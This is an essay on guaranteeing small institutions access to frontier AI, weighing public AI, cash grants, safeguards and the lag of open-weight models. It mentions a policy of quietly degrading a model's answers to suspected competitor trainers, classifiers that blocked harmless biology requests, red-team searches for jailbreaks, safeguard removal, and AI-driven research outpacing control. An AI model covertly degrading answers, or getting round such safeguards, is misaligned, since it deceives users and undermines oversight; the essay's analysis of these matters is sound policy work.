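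Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. He argues that if the dangers are so great, more of the best scientists should be working on them, though many people conclude instead that fewer people should have access. "Safety is error correction," he writes, pointing out that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. Researchers can't do this for systems they can't access, and the universities behind many of AI's breakthroughs can no longer afford to work at the frontier.

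Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski complains that the company assumed the decision was its to make. The complaint is fair, but the episode also shows that outsiders can sometimes correct a closed company through public criticism alone.

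Aviation is closer to an example of privileged access for watchdogs than of general release. Much of its progress came from accident investigators, a small group who have legal access to wreckage and flight recorders and publish what they find.

Konwinski supports openness within limits. He proposes a research commons, a shared institution with large-scale computing, state-of-the-art models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He admits it could not match the budgets of the largest developers. It would mainly serve researchers, so newsrooms and unions would benefit indirectly. A reporter covering an AI company, for example, could ask an outside expert to check its claims.

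### Leaks, capture and supervision

Each additional organization with access creates another opportunity for leaks or abuse. Hadshar concedes in an article for 80,000 Hours that the risk of catastrophic misuse would be much lower if only one actor had dangerous capabilities. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, notes that the June export controls followed a demonstration that users could remove the safeguards from Anthropic's models.

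Forethought's answer is to treat different abilities differently. A newspaper analyzing a budget, for example, does not need a model that will help with weapons design. Running the model on the developer's servers reduces the danger further, because a thief who broke into the newsroom could steal a password, which the developer can cancel, but not a copy of the model. This approach works less well for cyber abilities, because a reporter looking for spyware on a dissident's phone needs some of the same skills as the people who installed it. Forethought acknowledges that defensive and offensive hacking are hard to tell apart, and wants several parties to monitor early defensive use.

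Watchdogs can also be captured. A newspaper's owner may want a government contract, and a union's leaders may use AI against their internal rivals. More broadly, Hadshar herself warns that increasing government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for the government, and that software that helps citizens coordinate would also help plotters. Her answer is to balance many groups against each other, much as the framers of the US Constitution did.

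That balance would fail if one group chose all the others. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, objects that the president took control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. A president who could also decide which newspapers counted as trusted watchdogs would have a new way to reward friendly coverage. Any special access for the press would therefore need criteria set in law, and probably a right to appeal to a court.

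Supervised access might give watchdogs what they need without a general release. For example, an auditor could test a restricted model on the developer's premises, with every query recorded. Forethought supports this kind of monitoring. If developers refuse to share a powerful ability at all, Forethought wants trusted parties to at least see logs of how others use it. Those logs could be more useful to a legislature than a copy of the model. A committee investigating an abuse of power would learn more from seeing what the president's staff had asked the AI to do than from talking to the AI itself.

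Supervising AI use is hardest when the users are journalists. A reporter with leaked documents from an AI company can't safely upload them to a system whose logs the same company can read. An independent body could hold the logs instead, but it would learn a great deal about every ongoing investigation. For some stories, a weaker open-weight model on the newsroom's own computer would be better, even if the strongest model were free.

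### Where the two camps part

Supporters of an access floor and supporters of stronger systems for watchdogs both want to keep the most dangerous abilities from the general public, and both want AI for ordinary intellectual work to reach people who could not otherwise afford enough of it. In most local disputes, their proposals would have similar effects. A law firm opposing a town council, for example, buys its AI on the open market, so a floor near the best public model would remove most of the difference in quality between the two sides' systems, though not the difference in how much they use them. The proposals differ much more when a watchdog is investigating an AI company, a national government or a firm with access to the restricted tier.

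Their factual disagreement is over whether an institution with a weaker system can still catch what someone with a stronger one is trying to hide. It may be able to, because checking a claim is often easier than inventing a convincing lie, and a single leaked invoice can expose a clever cover-up. But if deception improves faster than detection, a weaker model could miss the evidence and also give the auditor false assurance that there was none.

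## The case against relying on access supplied by AI companies

A newsroom would probably get its model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whether that model is six months old or the one the president's staff use. Critics with very different politics object to this. Supporters of public AI want a supplier that answers to voters. Unions and their allies worry more about AI that employers use on workers than about AI that workers can use themselves. Others would rather give people money than AI access, and free-market writers want the government to stay out altogether.

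### A public option

Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) argue in *How public AI can strengthen democracy* that AI steered by corporations will tend to serve corporations. They want the US government to build its own models and offer them to everyone at a reasonable price. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier compares this "public option" to public roads and the postal service, and describes it as a counterbalance to AI companies, which would stay in business.

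The concentration that worries Sanders and colleagues extends beyond the chatbot companies. When they wrote, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had about two thirds of the world market for the cloud computing that AI runs on. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), divide the industry into layers, from chips through cloud computing and models to applications, and argue that a few companies dominate several of them. A company that dominates one layer can raise prices for everyone above it. A council choosing among three planning programs might have little real choice if all three run on the same model.

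A public service would put pressure on private ones by giving their customers an alternative. Suppose it could do the council's zoning job for $30, but its model missed a few of the contradictions a commercial agent would find for $50. The company would keep the council's business only if those extra findings were worth at least $20 to the council, or at least $70 if the company doubled its price. The same pressure would apply to privacy terms and to sudden changes in what a free tier includes. It would weaken as the public model fell behind, and disappear for jobs the public model could not do.

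Sanders and colleagues fear that without such an alternative, AI companies will follow Uber and Lyft, which investors subsidised for a decade until the two had driven out competitors and could raise prices. There are already small signs that companies are reducing free or open access. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its Qwen Code tool in April 2026, and cites a report that Meta is turning away from open-weight models.

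That second example is part of their answer to people who think open-weight models make a public service unnecessary. Private companies trained most of the strongest open-weight models and can stop releasing them. The models are also of little use until somebody pays for computers, maintenance and a usable interface. Tan and colleagues compare them to a library whose books are free, but which is so large that nobody can find anything without hiring a guide. They want public money to pay for the help people need to use the models, as well as for the models themselves. Tan and several co-authors work for organisations that build public AI or run public supercomputers, so they too would gain from the spending they recommend.

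A public service would struggle to match the companies' scale. Sanders and colleagues had in mind an agency about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. That looked ample in March 2024, when OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees. By early 2026, running ChatGPT for its users worldwide cost around $17 billion a year, according to *The Era of Cheap AI Is Over* (2026), an opinion article in the socialist magazine Jacobin. The proposed agency could have paid for about a tenth of that, with nothing left for training a model. Serving only small institutions would cost much less, though their AI agents would use far more tokens than the average person uses in chat.

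Models built with public computing would also struggle on quality. Tan and colleagues say European governments spread their computing time over so many national-language models that no single project had enough to build a frontier model. The largest current effort, OpenEuroLLM, which joins 20 institutions, has more than 10 million processor hours on four public supercomputers. Meta used about 31 million to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. Tan and colleagues concede that OpenEuroLLM's models are "still unremarkable" beside the best open-weight ones. Public computing has done better in narrower fields. The non-profit LAION used it to train a model that links language and sound. In January 2026 that model had 14 million downloads a month, more than twice as many as a popular small Llama model.

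The government could avoid some of these problems by contracting with private providers, as Sanders and colleagues suggest. But if it rents the model from OpenAI or the computers from Amazon, it again depends, at least for that layer, on the companies it was supposed to discipline. It might still get better terms than a town could alone.

A government could also switch off a public AI service. Sanders and colleagues recognise this danger and say that nobody should uproot an essential technology every four to eight years. Their safeguard is to hand public AI to democratic institutions that act in good faith. A newspaper that saw the US administration take Fable offline in June 2026, and then choose who could use new models, would want a stronger safeguard. Several public providers would help, and Fierce Network reports that Utah, Maine, Vermont and New York are among the states exploring public-interest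 approaches to AI infrastructure.

The companies' best reply is that their products are better, easier to use and often free. Tan and colleagues answer that "access is not governance, and it is not sovereignty." That is true, but a planner with an appeal due on Friday needs the better model more than a say in how its developer trains it. For small institutions, a public service would be most useful as a second supplier. It could handle letters and grant rules cheaply, keep working if a company changed its terms, and leave them free to buy a stronger model for a difficult case.

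### Power over how others use AI

A free chatbot does little for a warehouse worker whose employer uses AI to set shifts and wages. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation highly critical of the industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI is "a fight about power, not progress". Most of its examples concern people who never chose to use AI. Companies use intimate personal data to set customers' prices and workers' wages. The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency planned to use AI to judge whether federal employees' jobs were "mission critical", and a better AI subscription would not have given those employees any say in the decision.

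Labour organisations have therefore asked mainly for rights. Britain's Trades Union Congress published a draft law in 2024 that would make employers consult workers before using AI for high-risk decisions and let workers demand that a human review the result. In the United States, the AFL-CIO, the largest union federation, wants stronger collective bargaining over AI. On this view, an access programme can do harm if politicians offer workers free tools and then treat workplace AI as a settled issue.

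Supporters of access can reply that rights to information are worth little to people who cannot use the information. Suppose a law made a supermarket chain give the union a year of scheduling records for 3,000 workers. A research office of two people could not check roughly 700,000 shifts by hand, but with a capable model they could look for managers who cut the hours of union members. The union needs both the law and the model, but for this kind of work the law has to come first, because without it the model would have no records to search.

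A floor for small institutions would also subsidise AI that councils and small businesses, as employers, could use to monitor their staff. Its supporters rarely discuss this problem. A legislature could address it by requiring these employers to consult staff before spending subsidised tokens on hiring, scheduling or discipline. That would slow some useful projects, but it would give workers some control over publicly funded AI.

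AI Now also points out that local governments already have power over AI companies, because the companies need sites for their data centres. It cites the Netherlands and Chile, where local campaigns led to pauses in construction, and says that tax incentives for data centres could cost American states and towns billions of dollars. A council uses this power through its planning committee and doesn't need AI to do so. But if it relied on cheap tokens from a company that wanted to build a data centre locally, its members might hesitate to refuse permission. An allowance that the council could take to another provider would reduce that pressure.

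### Who pays for OpenAI's plan

In Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio makes a related complaint about OpenAI's April proposals, arguing that the company wants governments to pay for its expansion. The section on the "Right to AI" moves directly from underserved communities to investment credits and subsidies for the energy infrastructure that AI companies need. Salvaggio adds that underserved communities often bear the most direct burdens of data centres. The proposed public wealth fund would also tie social programmes to the industry's success, since every citizen would own part of the fund. OpenAI offered research projects on these ideas up to $100,000 in funding and up to $1 million in credits for its models.

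Salvaggio also compares the plan with OpenAI's record in California. SB 1047, a state bill, would have required outside audits of frontier models and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups. OpenAI lobbied Governor Newsom to veto the bill, and he did so in 2024. Salvaggio allows that the company may have objected more to the bill's details, or to regulation by a single state, than to its aims. California revived CalCompute in another law in 2025.

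These concerns give legislators a reason to look closely at the design of an access floor, but they don't show that it is a bad idea, because a seller can be right about what people need. A subsidy that people could spend only on ChatGPT would mostly help OpenAI. Frazier's version would let them choose any certified provider, and one suggested source of funding is a charge on the revenue of the largest model companies. The companies might pass some of that charge on to customers, but taxpayers would not have to cover the whole bill.

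### Cash instead of tokens

The cash objection is that, if the aim is fairness, it makes more sense to give people money than AI. Economists have long made a similar argument about aid in kind. With $10,000 in cash, the council could buy AI or pay its planner for an extra day a week for much of the year, whereas $10,000 worth of tokens would only give it AI. If most recipients would spend the cash on something else, that is good evidence that they needed other things more. British surveys already suggest this is true of the many firms that cannot identify a use for AI.

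One reply is that some benefits go to people outside the institution. When a newspaper exposes a rigged contract, taxpayers who have never bought a copy save money, so the paper will tend to do less of this work than the public would like. This is a good reason to support investigations, but it does not show that the support should come as AI tokens. A grant for investigative reporting would let the editor choose between paying for AI agents and hiring another reporter.

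Bargaining power is a better reason for help in kind. A town of 3,000 people cannot make a large AI company promise to keep the town's tax records out of training data, or to give six months' notice before withdrawing a model, but a government buying for thousands of towns might. Frazier proposes that the US Treasury negotiate bulk purchases from certified providers to supply every American with tokens, and the Treasury could ask for such terms in the same negotiations. A guaranteed quantity also protects a council against sudden price rises, whereas a fixed grant buys half as much if the price doubles. If capacity runs short, a provider may serve its largest customers first unless a contract reserves some capacity for everyone else.

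British broadband shows how help in kind can work. *From foodbanks to AI banks*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a food bank volunteer, describes a 2020 scheme that gave people the right to request a basic connection, and "social tariffs" that offer cheaper service to those who could not otherwise afford it. The volunteer, whose food bank also runs a phone and internet bank for the local council, expects AI to need something similar, with training and support as well as access. Georgetown Law's *Universal Broadband Summit Report* (2026) similarly reports that many American households lack an adequate computer or the skills to use a connection well. A small newsroom given cash for training may have no time to find a good course or judge the trainer's competence.

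Separating the negotiation of contracts from the funding would resolve much of the disagreement. A government could negotiate one contract with good prices and privacy terms, then give councils ordinary grants and let each decide how much AI to buy under it. The government would keep most of its bargaining power as long as enough councils used the contract. The case for a fixed allowance of tokens is weaker and rests mainly on shortages and volatile prices.

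### Leaving it to the market

Free-market critics object to any form of the programme. In *Welcome to the Machine*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, Crews (2026) argues that the greatest danger in AI policy is the entanglement of government and business. Crews says that grants and partnerships are selective and so favour well-connected companies, that smaller companies struggle with the attached reporting rules, and that government programmes rarely end when the need for them does. Crews sees a "caretaker attitude" in the "Right to AI" and would forbid the federal government to subsidise preferred technologies, arguing that capitalism already expands opportunity "through competition, innovation, and diffusion". Crews is also hostile to a universal basic income, so replacing tokens with cash would not resolve the objection.

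Crews and Salvaggio come from opposite political sides, but both distrust OpenAI's wealth fund and think that public money would tie the state to the company's interests. Salvaggio faults OpenAI for undermining concrete steps towards public infrastructure, whereas Crews wants federal agencies to cut back their own use of AI.

Falling prices are another argument against relying on supplied access. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that the price of output from a GPT-4-level model fell more than fortyfold between early 2023 and early 2025, but warns that providers were selling below cost to win customers. Jyn, the software developer, expects models as good as today's best to run on ordinary hardware within three to six years. If that happens, a council could keep one in its own office, and who supplies access would matter much less. Competition can also lower prices for everybody without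 a subsidy that has to be renewed, an advantage that Georgetown Law's report recognises for broadband.

Wheeler replies that falling prices alone will not close the gap. Part of the reason may be that competition does not last. Wheeler says, in a passage quoted in Mireles's *Regulating AI* (2026), that technological transitions produce bottlenecks that become "the birthplace of durable private power". Ramzanali and Wheeler therefore think that control of infrastructure will decide whether oligopolists or entrepreneurs build the next generation of applications. Prices may also fall unevenly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found declines faster than the usual pace for computer chips only among cheap and mid-priced models, so a tenant may still be unable to afford the model that an opposing lawyer uses.

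The American figures on adoption support Wheeler up to a point. Early in 2026 larger firms pulled further ahead of small ones, although all of them could use a chatbot for free. But this is also a problem for the access floor, because subsidies only make tokens cheaper, and if low prices cannot close the gap, subsidies alone cannot either. Wheeler's reply supports training, technical help and rules against unfair treatment by suppliers more than it supports an allowance.

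If the allowance covers a fixed amount of work, its cost falls with the price of that work. If the price of the council's $50 job fell to $5, the government's bill for it would fall by 90% too. The programme would therefore be expensive only if the optimists about prices were wrong. This gives supporters a good answer to the charge that they are spending money on a problem that will solve itself, but it does not answer Crews, who would object to the entanglement even if the programme were cheap.

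### Which objections reject the proposal

Crews would scrap the guarantee entirely, and a legislature cannot meet that objection by choosing a different supplier. People who would give cash instead also reject guaranteed access to AI, but they accept that the government should help, and many councils would spend some of the money on AI anyway.

Public ownership changes the supplier but keeps the minimum level of access. It can also keep the upper limit, provided the public body runs its models on its own computers. If it released its strongest models for anyone to download, as some supporters of public AI would like, users could remove the safeguards. Tan and colleagues themselves say that open models are often less safe than closed ones. Salvaggio's complaint about OpenAI is mostly about who pays and who profits, so a levy on AI companies and a free choice of provider would address much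 of it.

The labour objection is harder to classify, because rights to consultation and human review are compatible with any version of the floor, whoever supplies it. Those rights would also make a union's access more useful. AI Now goes further and wants public-centred innovation "without AI at the center". A council that agreed might spend the money on a full-time planner and use AI only where the planner asked for it.

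## Where the upper limit is set and whether it holds

A public body or company that supplies AI to a town council has to decide what the council may not do with it. Few supporters of universal access object to such limits in principle, but supporters disagree about which abilities to withhold, who should choose them, and how long anyone can keep them out of general use.

### Why restrict anything

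A product for everybody also reaches the few people who want to do serious harm. Suppose one in ten million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users wanted to start an epidemic and lacked only expert help. That would be 90 people. If a model helped them, a single success could do more damage than any amount of good planning advice could offset. The proportion is invented, and most people with this aim would still fail because they lack a laboratory, money or patience. But the argument holds as long as the number is above zero and the harm is large enough, and the good conduct of other users reduces neither.

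The same reasoning is much weaker for ordinary harms. A swindler who uses AI to write better letters costs victims money, but banks and police can respond. So the argument supports withholding a few abilities that could cause a catastrophe, but gives little reason to withhold capable AI in general.

Restriction also lets developers correct mistakes. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can close an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model, as *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes. That paper is from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, argue for more open science, but they too know of no way to enforce safeguards on weights after a broad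 release. This favours waiting when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, because the developer can still release it later. But waiting disadvantages everyone who would have used the model well.

The "good-faith actor principle" turns these arguments into a rule. Under it, frontier technology should be safe in the hands of people who set out to do good, but need not be safe in the hands of those who set out to do harm, because they should not have it. Governments already treat nuclear and biological technology this way. The principle comes with three levels of access. Anyone can use a universal technology, only vetted users can use a restricted one, and a controlled one is available only to its developer and perhaps a few testers. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, leading models at the end of 2025, were universal. Companies have often restricted their base models, which have not yet been trained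 to behave as assistants. A staged release starts at the controlled level and gradually widens access.

The principle favours restricted systems over universal ones when the two conflict, because training a model to be safe with every possible user may make it brittle and suppress some useful behaviour. That reasoning is plausible for research tools but a poor basis for serving small institutions. Checking the intentions of every small business would be far too expensive, and registration as a company is weak evidence of good intentions because anyone can register one. Guaranteeing access on this scale requires systems that are safe enough to give to strangers, with vetting reserved for more powerful systems.

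### Ways to bound a system

The simplest way to set the limit is to withhold the whole model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. This prevents outsiders from misusing the model unless they steal it, but it also denies them everything else the model does well, including harmless work such as reading zoning decisions.

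A decision to withhold a model may only delay its release. Anthropic at first judged a Mythos-class model too dangerous to release, but two months later it released Fable 5, the first model of that class that the public could use (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic spent the interval building safeguards, and defenders could use the time to repair software. A delay works best against dangers that people can fix in the meantime. It also gives early users a lead over everyone else, which matters if a council's opponent is one of them.

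The third method is to sell one model in two versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

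When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said that separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They also look for distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. In early data, more than 95% of sessions never switched models. The company can also lift one safeguard at a time, so that a vetted biologist gets help with biology but still can't use the model for hacking.

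Classifiers make mistakes, and Anthropic deliberately set these to flag harmless requests rather than miss harmful ones. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, including harmless ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut its biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work with both helpful and harmful uses in fields such as virology and toxicology. A union safety officer asking what a solvent does to the lungs might well still have been blocked.

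For newsrooms, the problem is data retention. To catch new kinds of misuse, Anthropic decided to keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, even for business customers and those who reach the model through another company. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee looks at it. A reporter with a confidential source may still find that unacceptable. The safeguards that make a strong model fit for general release therefore make it less suitable for newsrooms, one of the four groups the proposal is meant to help.

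A developer can also leave dangerous material out of training. Moonshot, a Beijing company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and published as an open-weight model on 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Removal suits open-weight models because it doesn't depend on a filter that the developer has to operate. But even with the material removed, the model scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had scored 33%. This is probably because Moonshot was trying hard to improve the model's coding, and finding flaws in programs uses many of the same skills as writing programs. According to the launch post, Kimi K3.1 Pro is also Kimi K3 with much more of the later stages of training,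 so it inherited whatever Kimi K3 had already learned.

Caps on quantity or autonomy are the remaining option, but it is hard to find a developer that relies on them for safety. Companies do limit use, but mostly because they are short of computing power. Anthropic, for example, planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks in June, then charge for it separately until it had more capacity. A cap would also be a blunt way to stop hacking. In AISI's tests, each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on a simulated company network cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). The council's search through its old zoning decisions costs $50, so any spending limit low enough to prevent the attack would also prevent the search. Requiring a person to approve each stage of an agent's work would protect an honest council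 from the agent's errors, but it would do little to stop a malicious user, who would be the one giving approval.

### Who sets the thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Developers set most of these thresholds themselves and define them differently for each danger.

In biology, the usual question is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Anthropic calls this uplift, meaning help towards serious harm that the person could not have got elsewhere, such as from a search engine. The company has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new kinds. In the system card it published in September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

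Nobody can test directly whether a model would help someone make a weapon, so developers use related tasks. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to predict how genetic changes would affect shell assembly in a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The model did better than specialised protein models, although nobody had trained it for the task. Anthropic concluded that the same ability that made the model promising for medicine also made it worrying. It was also no longer certain that blocking a short list of weapons-related requests was enough, which is why Fable 5's first biology filter was so broad.

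Cyberattack ability is easier to measure, because an evaluator can build a network and see whether the model gets in. Axios reported that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. In July the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a complete attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models that the evaluators did not name. Somebody still has to decide whether a score of 30%, 50% or 80% makes a model too dangerous for the public, and the answer depends on how well hospitals and water companies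 defend themselves.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research applies if AI is making the company's progress much faster, or if the company expects it to. On 10 November 2026, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. METR, an independent evaluator, had published its own findings five days earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. The danger comes mainly from a developer using its own models to build stronger ones before anyone has worked out how to control them, and has little to do with what a council might type.

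The evidence on AI research is also the most secret. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable motive, and METR at least had the right to disclose that the redactions existed. But a legislator who wanted to know whether Anthropic had put its threshold in the right place would have to trust Anthropic and METR, because they had seen the evidence and the legislator had not.

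Asawa and Gonzalez object to this arrangement more generally. Companies decide which outsiders test a model, when they get it, what they may examine and how much they may publish. The companies also understand the dangers best, and could gain from rules that shut out competitors. Asawa and Gonzalez compare AI with medicine, where a company develops a drug but regulators, advisory bodies and outside researchers help decide whether it is safe to sell. They want new public-interest institutions that can do frontier research themselves, because a regulator who learns everything from the companies can't do much to correct them.

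The limit can also move without any published threshold. In early December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic said it would block all customers, including vetted users, from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. This followed reports that the US National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research. The caution may well have been right, but a security firm with a contract for the restricted tier lost part of what it had bought.

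### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026 the US government overruled a company's judgement about where the limit lies. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department placed export controls on both. The order required Anthropic to block non-American users, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026). Checking eligibility was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew the models from nearly everyone, including American councils and firms that the order did not mention.

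According to Quartz (2026), the US government, AISI and outside organisations spent thousands of hours before the launch attacking the models' safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. At the time, Anthropic said that AISI had made some progress towards one. It also said that preventing all universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely. The technique that later led the government to act was narrower than a universal jailbreak.

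Both models returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique behind the order "in over 99% of cases". That result is encouraging for one technique but provides little evidence about others. It also suggests that the company could have fixed the problem without cutting off every user for nearly three weeks, if the government had let the models keep running in the meantime.

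An executive order in the same month created a "voluntary framework" under which the government can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a Lawfare analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice, partly because OpenAI had limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Companies that want to stay below the limit therefore have to guess where it is.

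The episode gives small institutions a reason to want a contract that guarantees a named substitute. The contract could require the supplier to provide the next-best model within a day if a government withdraws the first. According to PYMNTS, many businesses have instead become more interested in open-weight models, including Chinese ones, because neither the seller nor a government can easily take them back. The order was meant to contain dangerous abilities, but it increased demand for models that nobody controls after release.

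### How close the public tier is to the top

Fable 5.2 led the publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026, scoring 368 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). So the best model the public could buy was the guarded version of a model whose less guarded version remained restricted. Anthropic said the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had broadly comparable scores wherever the classifiers were not triggered. Where they were triggered, Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8.

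The upper limit therefore does not have to make a council's AI less intelligent. On rezoning, contracts or budgets, a council with Fable 5.2 has essentially the same system as a vetted laboratory with Mythos 5.2. If the council gets a weaker model, that is because of its budget, and it would be misleading to call this a safety measure. The exception is work close to a restricted subject. When a council's IT officer asks for help testing the town's own network, the request looks a lot like an attacker's, and the older model may answer it. The verification programme for cybersecurity could solve this if it accepts a town with one IT officer as well as large security firms.

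The bigger difference in general ability is between the models companies sell and those they have not released. Anthropic and OpenAI said their cryptography findings came from tests of unreleased models. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the scores on the index earlier with private models. Public rankings cannot measure this lead. People who worry about coups and corporate power have more reason to ask about these unreleased systems than about Mythos, because a journalist investigating a developer would gain little from a version of Fable with fewer filters.

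### What a lag is worth

If councils were guaranteed AI systems no more than six months behind the frontier, the ability they lost would depend on how fast AI was improving. METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

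The length of task that the leading model can handle doubles every 3.6 months, so a model that has only just reached the leader's level of L months ago is behind by a factor of 2^(L/3.6). That factor is about 3 for a six-month lag and about 10 for a twelve-month lag. If the leader succeeds at 24-hour tasks 50% of the time, a model six months behind has the same success rate on tasks of about seven and a half hours, and a model a year behind has it on tasks of under two and a half hours.

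The last column of the table gives the same gaps if progress became twice as fast again, which is a hypothetical case:

| Lag behind the leader | Gap in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Gap in task length, doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | about 100 times |

A promise to keep the guaranteed model within a fixed number of months of the best public model would lose value as progress sped up, even if the supplier kept it. A law could instead require the guaranteed model to handle tasks at least half as long as those the best public model can handle. At the present rate of progress, that would allow a lag of 3.6 months, and the permitted lag would shrink if progress accelerated.

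The calculation assumes that the trailing model follows the same curve as the leader, only later. That is true by design if a council gets last spring's Fable, but less certain for open-weight models, which other companies build. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, used METR's data to estimate doubling times of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones. It put the lag at about 4.4 months and the gap in task length at a factor of 1.74, which is 2^(4.4/5.5).

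If those two rates had continued, the open models would have closed the gap in about eleven months. But the leaders seem to have sped up since. At METR's newer rate of 3.6 months, they would slowly pull ahead if open models still took 3.9. The estimates cover different periods and sets of tasks, so this small difference may not be real. For now, it is fair to treat the two curves as roughly parallel.

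Comparing models by task length also overstates the practical difference for much of the work small institutions do. Mozilla thinks either kind of model is good enough for jobs of less than eight hours, and most of a council's paperwork takes less time than that. The gap matters more for the longest jobs and for contests against an opponent with the better system.

### Open-weight models catching up

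Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a public closed model matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. By the formula above, the best public closed models could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as Kimi could and about 3 times as long as Ergo could. A council that refused to use Chinese models would therefore be nearly three months further behind.

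*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring the whole history of the gap with one set of benchmarks, since people design each benchmark for the models of its time, so it helps to compare several estimates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives one for hacking. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced it in October, before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

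| What the estimate compares | Source and date | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, US models only | Raschka, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla, September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Hacking | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Open-weight models seem to trail slightly further in hacking than in general ability. AISI's estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed by July. In December, AISI found that the July estimate still broadly held.

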